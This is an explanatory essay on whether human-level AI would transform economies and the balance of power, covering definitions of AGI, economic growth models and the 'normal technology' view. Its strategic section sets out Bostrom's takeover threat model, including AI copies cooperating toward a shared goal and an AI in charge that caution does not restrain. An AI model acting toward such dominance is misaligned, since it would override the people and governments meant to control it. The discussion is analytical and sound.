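# Whether human-level AI would change economies and the balance of power in ways that today's machine learning does not

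## Narrow systems, today's models and human-level AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what people need intelligence to do. For most of the field's history, each successful program did one task, such as reading postcodes or flagging stolen credit cards. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies have sold systems that write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, and several of these companies say openly that they want to build AI that matches people in all areas. Researchers dispute whether reaching that goal would change economies and the balance of power in ways that machine learning, the technique behind all these systems, does not already. They disagree partly about facts, but a good deal of the dispute comes from people using the same words for different things.

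### How a machine learns from examples

A conventional program is a list of instructions. In machine learning, engineers instead supply examples and a way of scoring answers, and a training procedure searches for settings that score well. Nearly all current AI uses neural networks, whose settings are a very large set of numbers called weights. A network that sorts photographs, for example, turns each image into a probability for every possible label, such as "cat" or "dog". The weights start out random, so the first answers are random too. For each photograph, the training procedure compares the network's answer with the correct label, works out which way to move each weight to make that label more probable, and shifts every weight slightly that way. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) against building human-level AI, explains that essentially all modern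 networks learn by repeating this procedure a huge number of times. The trained network can label new photographs, provided they resemble its examples.

That proviso is why critics called the systems of the 2010s pattern recognisers. Such a network learns whatever regularities connect pictures to labels, and it fails when those regularities change. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the systems were brittle, needed enormous amounts of data, could not handle situations that differed slightly from their training, and had to be reworked by researchers for every new task. Systems like these, built for one kind of task, are called narrow AI. The best-known example is AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at or above the level of the best professionals but, as *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) notes, cannot do anything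 else.

Chollet also argued that skill is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn something else. A chess program doesn't need that ability, because engineers can give it almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Its skill is then largely a product of the engineers' intelligence.

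### From one task to many

Language models are trained by the same procedure on a different task. The network learns to predict the next piece of a text, using a body of writing that includes a large fraction of all the good prose ever published. Some people call language models narrow because they train on this single task. Aguirre thinks this is misleading, because the texts include legal arguments, computer code and worked sums, and a model cannot predict them well without getting better at law, programming and arithmetic. After this stage, developers train the model further by rewarding useful answers and correct solutions. To make an agent, they connect the model to tools such as web search and let it repeatedly act and check the result.

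Today's models produce results very different from the image sorter's. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), cites one project in which AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and another in which AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand weaknesses in Linux, the operating system on which most servers run. Such runs are still expensive, but no one built a separate system for either project.

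Breadth has therefore become a matter of degree. Google DeepMind's 2023 framework, *Levels of AGI*, still sorted systems into narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replaced these two categories with a scale of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) records their objection to treating breadth as a yes-or-no property.

Researchers call the abilities of the new systems jagged because a system exceeds experts at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. The failures are also hard to predict. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes them as local and opaque, meaning that a correct answer to one question is little evidence that the system will answer a similar-looking question correctly. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives an example from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. On a task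 about chess endgames, the agent kept proposing invalid positions. It had chess software already loaded and could have written a short check, which is the kind of work it excels at, but it continued with the failed approach. Memory is another weakness. According to *A Definition of AGI* (2025), the systems of that year could not keep learning after training, so they had to pick up the context of a job afresh in every interaction.

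### Four definitions of AGI

The usual name for a machine without such gaps is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Its definitions agree less than they seem to.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back to Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on future arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in practically any phase of industrial or military operations. His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses an economic standard, defining the term as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

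Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, regardless of what a system has accomplished. If two systems reach the same skill, the more intelligent is the one that started with less built-in knowledge, saw fewer examples, and had to go further beyond what it had seen. Google (2025) defined AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". *Levels of AGI* had earlier set out a scale from "Emerging" (equal to an unskilled person) through "Competent" (equal to the median skilled adult on most tasks) to "Superhuman" (better than everyone). It rated the language models of 2023 as "Emerging", the lowest of these levels.

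A hypothetical agent beats the median professional at most desk tasks that take a day or less, including drafting contracts, writing code and reading medical records. But it remembers nothing from one assignment to the next, and it needs thousands of worked examples to learn a trade unlike anything in its training, while an apprentice needs a dozen.

| Definition | What counts | Is the agent AGI? |
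|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Replacing people in any phase of industry or war | No. It cannot run a mine for a year if it forgets each day |
| OpenAI | Outperforming people at most valuable work, with high autonomy | Unclear. It depends on how much paid work divides into single days at a desk |
| Chollet | Learning new skills efficiently | No. It learns far more slowly than a person |
| Google | Matching people at most cognitive tasks | Yes |

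Not all of Google's researchers would give the last answer. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing ten faculties separately, including learning, memory and reasoning, and comparing each score with those of a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. The imaginary agent would fall below the median on learning and memory, and Burnell and colleagues expect a system with even one such weakness to struggle with some real work. The comparison group has also changed, from skilled adults to educated adults in general.

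Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applied a similar test to a real claim, that the systems of 2024 and 2025 already were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on levels of capability, psychological testing or learning new skills, and remained undecided under economic definitions for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and newer systems could change particular verdicts, but the definitions would still measure different things.

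Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, concluded in a 2026 essay that the term AGI is no longer useful. She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single point from far away. When all AI was narrow, people could refer loosely to "general" AI and be understood. If abilities had then risen evenly, from mouse to chimpanzee to human, a machine would have met all the definitions at about the same time. But they rose unevenly, and the best systems are now inside the cloud, meeting some definitions and falling well short of others. As a result, some serious people claim that AGI has arrived while others think it is a decade or more away. Toner wants people who expect a sudden change to name the milestone they think will cause it. Her candidates include AI that does all AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

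Her advice is sound for argument but harder to follow where the word already has legal consequences. Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)* cites a report that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied AGI to systems capable of generating $100 billion in profits.

The term "human-level AI" is also imprecise because, as Aguirre points out, people differ greatly at any given task, and a machine can be far above them in one respect and far below in another. The term is usable if it means AI that could replace people, however little it resembles them. Such AI could do practically all the cognitive work people do, at no greater cost, and learn new work as readily as they do. It would be much better than any person at many things. It need not have a body, so it could not take over work such as digging, nursing and cooking without capable robots.

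### Three meanings of "fundamentally different"

Someone who calls human-level AI fundamentally different from today's machine learning may mean that it would work differently inside, that it could do different things, or that it would affect the world differently. People shift from one meaning to another, which is usually a mistake.

Proving that a system merely finds patterns would not establish a limit on what it can do. The image sorter and the language model both learn through small adjustments to weights, yet one can only label pictures while the other can draft a contract. A chess program and a grandmaster may also arrive at the same move in very different ways. Gubrud separated abilities from inner workings in 1997, when he wrote that his systems need not be conscious or modelled on the brain, and Burnell and colleagues likewise judge what a system accomplishes, not how. Inner workings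 still matter as evidence of what else a system can do. A person who writes excellent code can be relied on to notice when an approach keeps failing, but Claude Code's chess endgames show that we cannot safely assume the same of a machine that acquired its skill differently.

A system's abilities do not determine its effects either. Google DeepMind researchers conceded in 2023, in a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *Here is how far we are to achieving AGI according to DeepMind*, that an image generator ranked "Expert" might be only "Competent" in practice, because most users cannot write the prompts that produce its best results. A system that is right on average may be of little use to someone who cannot tell when it is wrong. Effects also depend on diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, and on the changes in work and organisation that it requires. Sun observes that even electricity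 took decades to diffuse.

Falling prices can also change AI's effects, even if its abilities don't improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. This is an extrapolation, and they warn that demand for larger models could absorb much of the saving. They add that if progress continues past human level, the result may be better described as a series of upheavals than as one large step.

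A technology can also have large effects without human-like abilities, as the steam engine and electricity did. Economists treat both as standard examples of general-purpose technologies, which are inventions that spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compares AI to both in *Our principles* (2026), though he expects AI to dwarf them. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on AI risk at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI entirely by its effects. In the definition that Sun quotes, it is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and it may do so "despite lacking many abilities humans have".

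### Economic and strategic impact

Economic impact covers growth, wages, and who receives the income, while strategic impact covers what states and armed groups can do to one another. Gubrud argued that both would follow from human-level AI because people, rather than materials or technology, limit the scale of industry and war, and a general replacement for the human brain would lift both limits at once.

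AI that can replace people in only some kinds of work can affect the economy and the balance of power to different degrees. A national economy consists of thousands of occupations, so a machine that masters a few of them changes total output only a little. METR's *AGI*, an overview by an organisation that tests AI systems, treats the effect on pay as an open question even for AI that could do nearly all desk work at expert level, because it depends on how fast firms adopt the AI and on what regulators allow. A much narrower ability may be enough to shift a military balance. The ability to find weaknesses in Linux would add little to national income, but a state that had it before its rivals could get into their networks. AI that took over the world's bookkeeping would raise output but leave armies much as they were.

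Unlike growth, which can make two countries richer at once, strategic impact is relative, so a weapon that both acquire may favour neither. It may still make both less safe. Gubrud thought fully automated arms production would destabilise a confrontation between roughly equal powers, because each side would fear building more slowly than the other.

Four positions on the main question recur in the literature. Some writers expect human-level AI to be a break with everything before it, because the supply of people would no longer limit production and war once a machine could replace them in practically all cognitive work. Others, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", expect the effects to spread gradually, with no threshold at human level. Karnofsky's concept allows that AI could transform economies or the balance of power without reaching human level,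 if a few powerful abilities became cheap enough. Sceptics hold that today's systems, however fluent, still only recognise patterns, so their progress is a poor guide to when, or whether, machines could take over people's work.

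## The case that human-level AI would be a break

The argument for a break starts with the claim that human-level AI would add to the number of workers, whereas earlier machines only made existing workers more productive. A tractor lets one farm worker do the work of several, but people still have to drive it, repair it and sell the grain, and the number of people grows slowly. Raising and training a person takes about twenty years. A firm that has trained one AI worker can copy it like any other file, and then pays only for the chips and electricity that run the copy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, add that the firm, unlike an employer of people, can copy its best performer.

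### Machines that supply the labour

Economists treat output as the joint product of labour and capital, meaning machines, buildings and software. A country that doubles both roughly doubles its output. A country that doubles only its capital gains less, because a second tractor does little for a farmer who can drive only one. A common formula for this is

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K capital, L labour and A the state of technology. The exponents match the present division of income, of which about a third goes to the owners of capital. Doubling K while L stays the same raises Y by 26%.

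Suppose an economy produces 100 a year with capital worth 200, a capital-output ratio of 2. It saves and invests 25% of its output, and 10% of its capital wears out each year. The 25 of investment replaces the 20 that wears out and adds 5, so capital grows by 2.5%. If the labour force does not grow, output rises by only 0.8%, and by less every year after that. Growth ends when output reaches about 112 and capital about 280, because the investment of 28 then only replaces the capital that wears out. A higher saving rate raises this limit but does not remove it. Rich countries have kept growing by inventing ways to make each worker more productive. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts the rate of this improvement at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

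Now let machines do all the work. New capital brings its own labour with it, so returns no longer diminish, and the formula shrinks to Y = A × K. Capital that grows by 2.5% raises output by 2.5%, and the higher output pays for another 2.5% the following year. The economy keeps growing even if nobody ever invents anything again. Its growth rate is

saving rate ÷ capital-output ratio − rate of wear = 25% ÷ 2 − 10% = 2.5%.

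Rich countries already grow nearly that fast. If firms can build machines that do workers' jobs, growth therefore lasts, but it is rapid only if people save more or the machines become cheap relative to what they produce.

The best-known growth figure in this literature depends on a high saving rate. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) simulate an economy in which machines can do every task that people do, which is their definition of AGI. It ends up growing by 18% a year. They assume the same capital-output ratio and wear as in the example above, so growth differs only because households save 56% of their income (56% ÷ 2 − 10% = 18%). Households in the model save this much because an investment earns 40% a year after wear. Real savers might respond differently. Trammell and Korinek think the saving rate could rise or fall, because people who live on capital income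 currently save more than wage earners do, but retired owners of capital might spend the proceeds.

Erdil and Besiroglu get a higher figure because their machines are cheaper. They call growth explosive when world output rises at least 30% above its previous peak within a year. From an estimate of the brain's computing speed (10^15 operations a second) and 2023 hardware prices, they calculate that an AI worker as productive as the average American would cost about $15,000. At that price, a saving rate of 20% is enough for explosive growth. Since they ignore wear, this implies about 67 cents of machines and AI workers for each dollar of yearly output, against $2 in the example. But if the brain computes ten times faster than they assumed, which is within the range of serious estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. They reply that the price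 of computing has been halving every two and a half years, a rate at which it would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

Their calculation also leaves out robots. Human-level AI on its own covers only cognitive work, but an economy of machines that make machines also has to dig, build and repair. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra writes that for a population of AIs to keep going if every person died, it would have to run robots that mine quartz, turn it into wafers and chips, put up buildings and power stations, and maintain all of them. She thinks such a population could exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. That is a personal judgement, and many people who already call today's systems AGI would find it wild. Trammell and Korinek's argument does not depend on a date. They argue that if machines that can do all work are possible at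 any price, rising wages will eventually make them cheaper than human workers.

### How fast, and with what effect on wages

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to perform them, and assume that machines can do steadily harder tasks over time. If human abilities have an upper bound, as the finite size of the brain suggests, machines eventually pass it and people run out of work. The simulations cover this case and one in which some of the work people can do always remains too hard for machines.

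| Scenario | What machines take over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Output grows about 2% a year and wages keep pace |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Wages rise a little, then collapse before the last task goes; output eventually grows 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years; output takes off sooner |
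| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail stays with people | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The periods of 20 and 5 years come from a guess that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made in 2023, so the table illustrates a mechanism rather than predicting dates. In it, the break comes before AI fully reaches human level. Wages collapse while some tasks still need people, because those tasks become too few to occupy everyone. The surplus workers then compete with machines and earn what a machine would earn. In the bout of automation, labour becomes scarce again once the economy has built enough machines to move people back into the work that only they can do.

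Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, compares the 18% with an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years. The two figures measure different things, because Acemoglu estimates the gain from the fairly small set of tasks he expects AI to perform in that time, whereas Korinek and Suh assume that it performs every task. Shenk judges that the evidence so far favours the sceptics. That evidence counts against full automation happening soon, but we can infer little from it about what full automation would do.

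The newest model in this line reaches almost the same growth rate with much weaker AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research institute of the AI developer Anthropic, models the American economy to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, output grows by 15% a year, and nearly one cognitive worker in five is unemployed, all without robots. The paper gives no probability for this scenario, and the 15% is the growth rate during a burst of automation, which need not last. But the scenario does suggest that the upheaval might show up in the growth rate well before human-level AI arrived.

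Regulation could prevent any of this. A law that kept AI out of courtrooms and hospitals, for example, would reserve some work for people, however capable AI became. But Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because the rules would have to hold for decades in nearly every country while the gains from breaking them grew and the cost of training AI fell. They cite England, which tried to keep the techniques of the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Smugglers carried out men, machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. This example supports their view less than it seems to, because it shows that a country can't keep a profitable technology from foreigners who want it, while the objection is about countries that decide not to use one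 themselves.

A related worry is that the existing population would not want everything a much larger AI workforce could make. Erdil and Besiroglu grant that this has some merit, since a larger human population adds consumers as well as workers and a larger AI population doesn't. They answer that lifting everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new inventions. People might still insist on human priests, judges or nurses. Korinek and Suh call such occupations "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them would keep wages rising even after machines could do everything. In a version of their model where a government holds back automation to make wages grow as fast as possible, output is eventually only a tiny fraction of what it could have been.

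### When machines also do the research

The argument so far holds technology fixed. If technology improves while machines do all the work, each machine can build more machines per year than its predecessors could, and the growth rate itself rises. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, asked under what conditions AI could produce such a "singularity". In the milder case, growth keeps accelerating but stays finite at every date. In the extreme case, which can arise once machines also do the research, output becomes infinite on a particular date. No real economy can do that, so the model must omit some limit that would slow growth before then.

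Research has this effect because a thousand factories can use one design at the same time. If an economy doubles its machines, output doubles, and if it also improves its designs, output more than doubles. The larger output then pays for more machines and more research. Erdil and Besiroglu believe that this loop drove most of economic history, as better technology fed more people, who had more ideas. The loop weakened when population growth later slowed in richer countries. AI workers would restore it, because the number of workers would again rise with output. The theory fits the long acceleration before 1900 reasonably well, although historians of growth dispute how reliable the early figures are.

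The condition for runaway growth is short. Let r be the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Korinek and Suh's condition, rearranged, is that growth explodes if

share of research tasks that machines do × r > share of production tasks that still need people.

Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32 for the United States, which means that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by a quarter. If machines do half of the tasks in both research and production, r times the automated share of research is 0.16. This is less than the 0.5 share of production tasks left to people, so growth does not explode. If machines do all the research, growth explodes even if people still perform up to 32% of production tasks. If machines do the same share of both, growth explodes once that share passes about 76%.

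This arithmetic assumes that plenty of one task can make up fairly well for a shortage of another. Aghion and colleagues show that if production has weak links, or tasks it can't do without, machines must take over every task before growth explodes. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also thinks that automating intelligence could well speed up growth but expects weak links to delay the large gains. The value of r may fall, too. If the easy discoveries come first, a better researcher can help only to a limited extent, because skill can't produce discoveries that aren't there to be made.

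Models that automate research alone give mixed results. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production raises growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research without production may not. In the 2026 scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, faster research adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030 even in the extreme case, because experiments still need physical work. But the model covers a short period and leaves out some of the feedback that could produce explosive growth. If AI systems improve AI itself, that process could move much faster than the wider economy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that shortages of computing power and data could slow this process as well.

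Growth must also stop somewhere, since the Earth has only so much land and sunlight. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this but conclude that output could rise about a hundredfold first, even if no one learned to use land or energy more efficiently. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries roughly a thousand times as much energy as people use, and cities cover about 1.5% of habitable land. A hundredfold rise at 30% a year would take just under eighteen years, long enough to transform the world. Construction delays worry them a little more. China's best sustained growth was around 10% a year, with single years near 15%, half of what explosive growth would require.

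Natural resources offer similar reassurance, since their owners receive less than 5% of income today. If that share stayed at 5%, Trammell and Korinek calculate, a fully automated economy would grow twenty times as fast as its technology improved, compared with one and a half times now, so technical progress of 1% a year would produce growth of 20%. But if some material proved indispensable, its owners would take a rising share of income, and growth would slow to a halt. Aghion and colleagues also warn against inferring too much from computers. Machines have become about a hundred billion times faster at arithmetic since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Power stations have improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics leave little room for further improvement.

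Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. That seems a fair reading of such models, which apply equations fitted to 2% growth to an economy nobody has observed. The models establish that human-level AI, combined with robots, would remove the reason growth has stayed slow. How far growth would then rise depends on quantities no one can yet measure, above all the price of an AI worker and the returns to research.

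### From a short lead to dominance

The strategic argument also begins with copying, but it does not depend on the whole economy changing first. The best-known version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources that would let its holder dominate the world. He thought the first project to build AI well beyond human level might gain such an advantage, even if its rivals were only slightly behind.

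He gave three reasons. The project could copy its AI, and so acquire in days a staff of scientists, programmers and analysts that a government would need decades to train. The copies might also think much faster than people do. In Bostrom's illustration, a mind running ten thousand times faster than a human one could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Finally, copies with the same goal could cooperate better than the members of large human organisations, because they would spend less effort on supervision, internal rivalry and keeping secrets.

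Whether a lead in AI becomes dominance depends on how long the lead is and how fast AI is improving. Suppose one country is six months ahead of its rivals. If the amount of useful work AI can do doubles every two years, the leader's AI can do 19% more than its rivals' AI, a gap they can tolerate. If the amount doubles every month, perhaps because the AI is improving itself, the leader's AI can do 64 times as much. Bostrom therefore expected a single winner if AI took days or weeks to go from human level to far beyond it, and several competing powers if it took decades.

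Economic growth alone would be too slow to give one country dominance within months. If one of two equal economies grows at Korinek and Suh's 18% a year and the other at 2%, the first is a little over four times as large after ten years. That is a commanding lead, but the weaker country has a decade to buy, copy or steal the technology. Faster dominance would have to come from AI research that speeds itself up, or from a military breakthrough that doesn't depend on a larger economy.

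Physical limits apply to large numbers of AI workers too. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but each copy needs chips to run on. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million AI workers, if each needed as much computing as a brain. A country with a tenth of that hardware could run at most 10 million, which is enormous for a research programme but small for an economy. The stock of chips has grown since then, but fast thinking doesn't shorten the time it takes to build a submarine or test a missile. Copies also have the same flaws, so a rival who finds a weakness in one has found it in all of them. Their cooperation helps their owner only if the goal they share is the owner's.

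Regulation would probably restrain military use of AI less than commercial use. A government willing to accept slower growth to keep AI out of its hospitals may still allow it in its weapons laboratories if it suspects that a rival has done the same. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect the control of advanced AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but not stopped it.

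Nuclear history is also the nearest thing to a test of Bostrom's argument. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to take control of the world. Its arsenal was small at first, and its leaders had moral and political reasons to hold back. Bostrom replied that caution and internal disagreement restrain human governments, and that an AI in charge might not be restrained by either. His reply applies only if the AI makes the decision. A government that used AI as a tool would still have scruples and would still fear retaliation from enemies who already have nuclear weapons.

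Those enemies might not wait to see whether a short lead is decisive. A country that expects to fall permanently behind within months has a reason to sabotage or attack the leader's data centres while it still can. The belief that a short lead will be decisive can therefore start a war even if it is false.

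## The case that AI's effects spread gradually, with no threshold at human level

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's abilities and people's use of them change at different speeds. They expect the economic effects to take decades, however fast the abilities improve. They therefore dispute a premise of the arguments for a break, that once machines can do a kind of work, they will soon be doing it.

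Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean weak. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan acknowledged that AI may change the world as much as electricity did. Their view also does not depend on AI progress stalling. Some readers adopted it after OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed them, which Narayanan and Kapoor called strange in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They wrote that a weak model does not support their thesis and that a breakthrough would not count against it. This makes the thesis hard to test by examining AI systems, and the relevant evidence is in workplaces.

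### From a new method to a reorganised workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a program that helps people write code. People then learn to use the products, and finally firms, professions and governments adapt their organisation and rules.

Some invented figures show why the later stages matter most in this argument. Suppose the four stages take 2, 3, 5 and 20 years, or 30 in all. If AI made the first stage, invention, ten times faster, the total would fall only to 28.2 years. Real stages overlap, and experience with products feeds back into research, but faster invention still saves little time if the later stages stay slow.

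Even invention has limits, because computing is expensive and researchers crowd around popular ideas. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, though nearly all current AI depends on them.

Product development is slower because a system that can do a task may not do it reliably. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, and it could learn this way because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed companies to collect better data, but this took over two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill. Some faults also appear only in use. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether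 a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test data partly contained the answer.

Users then need time to learn when they can trust a product and to change their habits. Reorganisation usually takes longest, because it requires many people to agree. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts individual behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still used decades-old statistical formulas, partly because simple formulas are easier to check. This is good evidence of delay where mistakes are dangerous, but weaker evidence of delay in work such as drafting advertisements.

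### How factories electrified

Their main historical example is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David (1990) dates the light bulb to 1879 and Thomas Edison's power stations in New York and London to 1881. Around 1900, electricity supplied only about 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, put its share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

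In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Owners who first bought electric motors often kept the shafts and used each motor to turn a section that drove a group of machines. They gained little. The large gains came when they gave every machine its own motor. Engineers could then place machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, which moved materials through the factory faster. Factory buildings could be lighter and have a single storey, and workers could alter one section without stopping the others.

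Owners waited because a working factory designed for shafts was too valuable to scrap. Electricity was also expensive until large regional power stations replaced the small generators in individual plants. That shift began in earnest between 1914 and 1917 and required political changes as well as engineering. For about three decades, manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used to make it had grown by less than 1% a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

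David and Wright credit changes in the labor market as well as electricity. More than a million Europeans a year migrated to the United States in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws stopped them. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than ten years earlier, which gave firms a reason to keep experienced workers and use them better.

This history is good evidence for a long delay but weaker evidence for gradual change. A factory owner who had watched productivity rise slowly since the 1890s would have had little warning of the surge in the 1920s. If AI followed the same timetable, late 2026, four years after ChatGPT, would correspond to the mid-1880s, and the surge would be more than thirty years away. But two of the causes of delay are weaker for AI. A firm doesn't have to abandon a building to rent software over the internet, and the price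 of using AI for a given task is already falling fast. The remaining cause, that nobody yet knows how best to organize work around the technology, applies to AI as much as it did to electric motors.

### Why AGI would not resemble the atomic bomb

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose success was unmistakable and whose effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI. A nuclear explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, had reached its goal. The bomb then helped bring the Second World War to a quick end and changed relations between states.

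If a system met some definitions of AGI but not others, as the hypothetical desk-work agent does, people would disagree about whether AGI had arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example is an improved version of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that could search the web and run code. The improved version would beat everyone at chess by downloading a chess engine, but it would learn nothing from the games.

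Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if AGI is defined by its effects, people could recognise it only in retrospect, after it had spread through the economy. For example, whether AI can outperform medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, which nobody could learn from testing the AI in a laboratory.

They expect no immediate effect because the product would still have to pass through the later stages. For the same reason, they doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. Its rivals would soon catch up, and a lead of a few months would matter little in a process lasting decades.

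The contrast with the bomb is more convincing for the economy than for the balance of power. Both essays leave out military AI. Slow diffusion does not answer Bostrom's argument if the leader's advantage comes from a military breakthrough, which could happen before the rest of the economy has adopted AI. Even in the economy, change can be abrupt without a recognisable threshold, as with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations.

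### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that people would lose control once AI passed some level of ability. They define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to change one's surroundings. If a bank let a model transfer money as well as read its accounts, the model would have much more power but the same capability. They criticise Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for mixing the two in his definition of "powerful AI". His definition includes proving theorems, which is a capability, but also ordering materials and directing experiments, which an AI can do only if people let it.

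People can also control an AI without approving its every action, by restricting its access, auditing it, monitoring it and having it stop automatically when it crosses a set limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to use such controls, with some pressure from regulators, because a poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, the most cautious of four leading companies, has the best safety record, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But four companies are a small sample, and a car crash is far easier to notice and blame on someone than a bad business decision.

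In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Narayanan for the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra raised a harder case, in which chief executives let AI make all their decisions because every competitor does. Narayanan said that the world was "definitely headed" there, though over decades, and compared it to how no company can now compete without the internet. His answer weakens the distinction between capability and power, because an executive who would go bankrupt by overruling the AI keeps the right to do so but can hardly use it. A forum discussion, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, questions whether "normal" is the right word for such a world.

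### Why people would still have work

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep working because automation changes which work is valuable. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheap, and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so the tasks that count toward its definition change as automation advances.

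Most jobs before the Industrial Revolution were manual, but many factory workers now program, monitor and repair machines. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more people will similarly specify what AI should do and check the results. They also note that most jobs involve many tasks. A lorry driver inspects the vehicle, secures the load, keeps food cold and deals with customers, so a machine that could drive on motorways would do only part of the job.

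Radiology is a popular example. About a decade ago, Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. In 2025, the magazine Prospect reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than at the time of Hinton's remark.

But all these machines did only part of a job, whereas human-level AI could also learn the jobs people moved to. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that in chess a human partner adds almost nothing to a machine. They think few other kinds of work are like this, because few depend so heavily on rapid calculation. This prediction about AI's limits is separate from their argument that AI will spread slowly.

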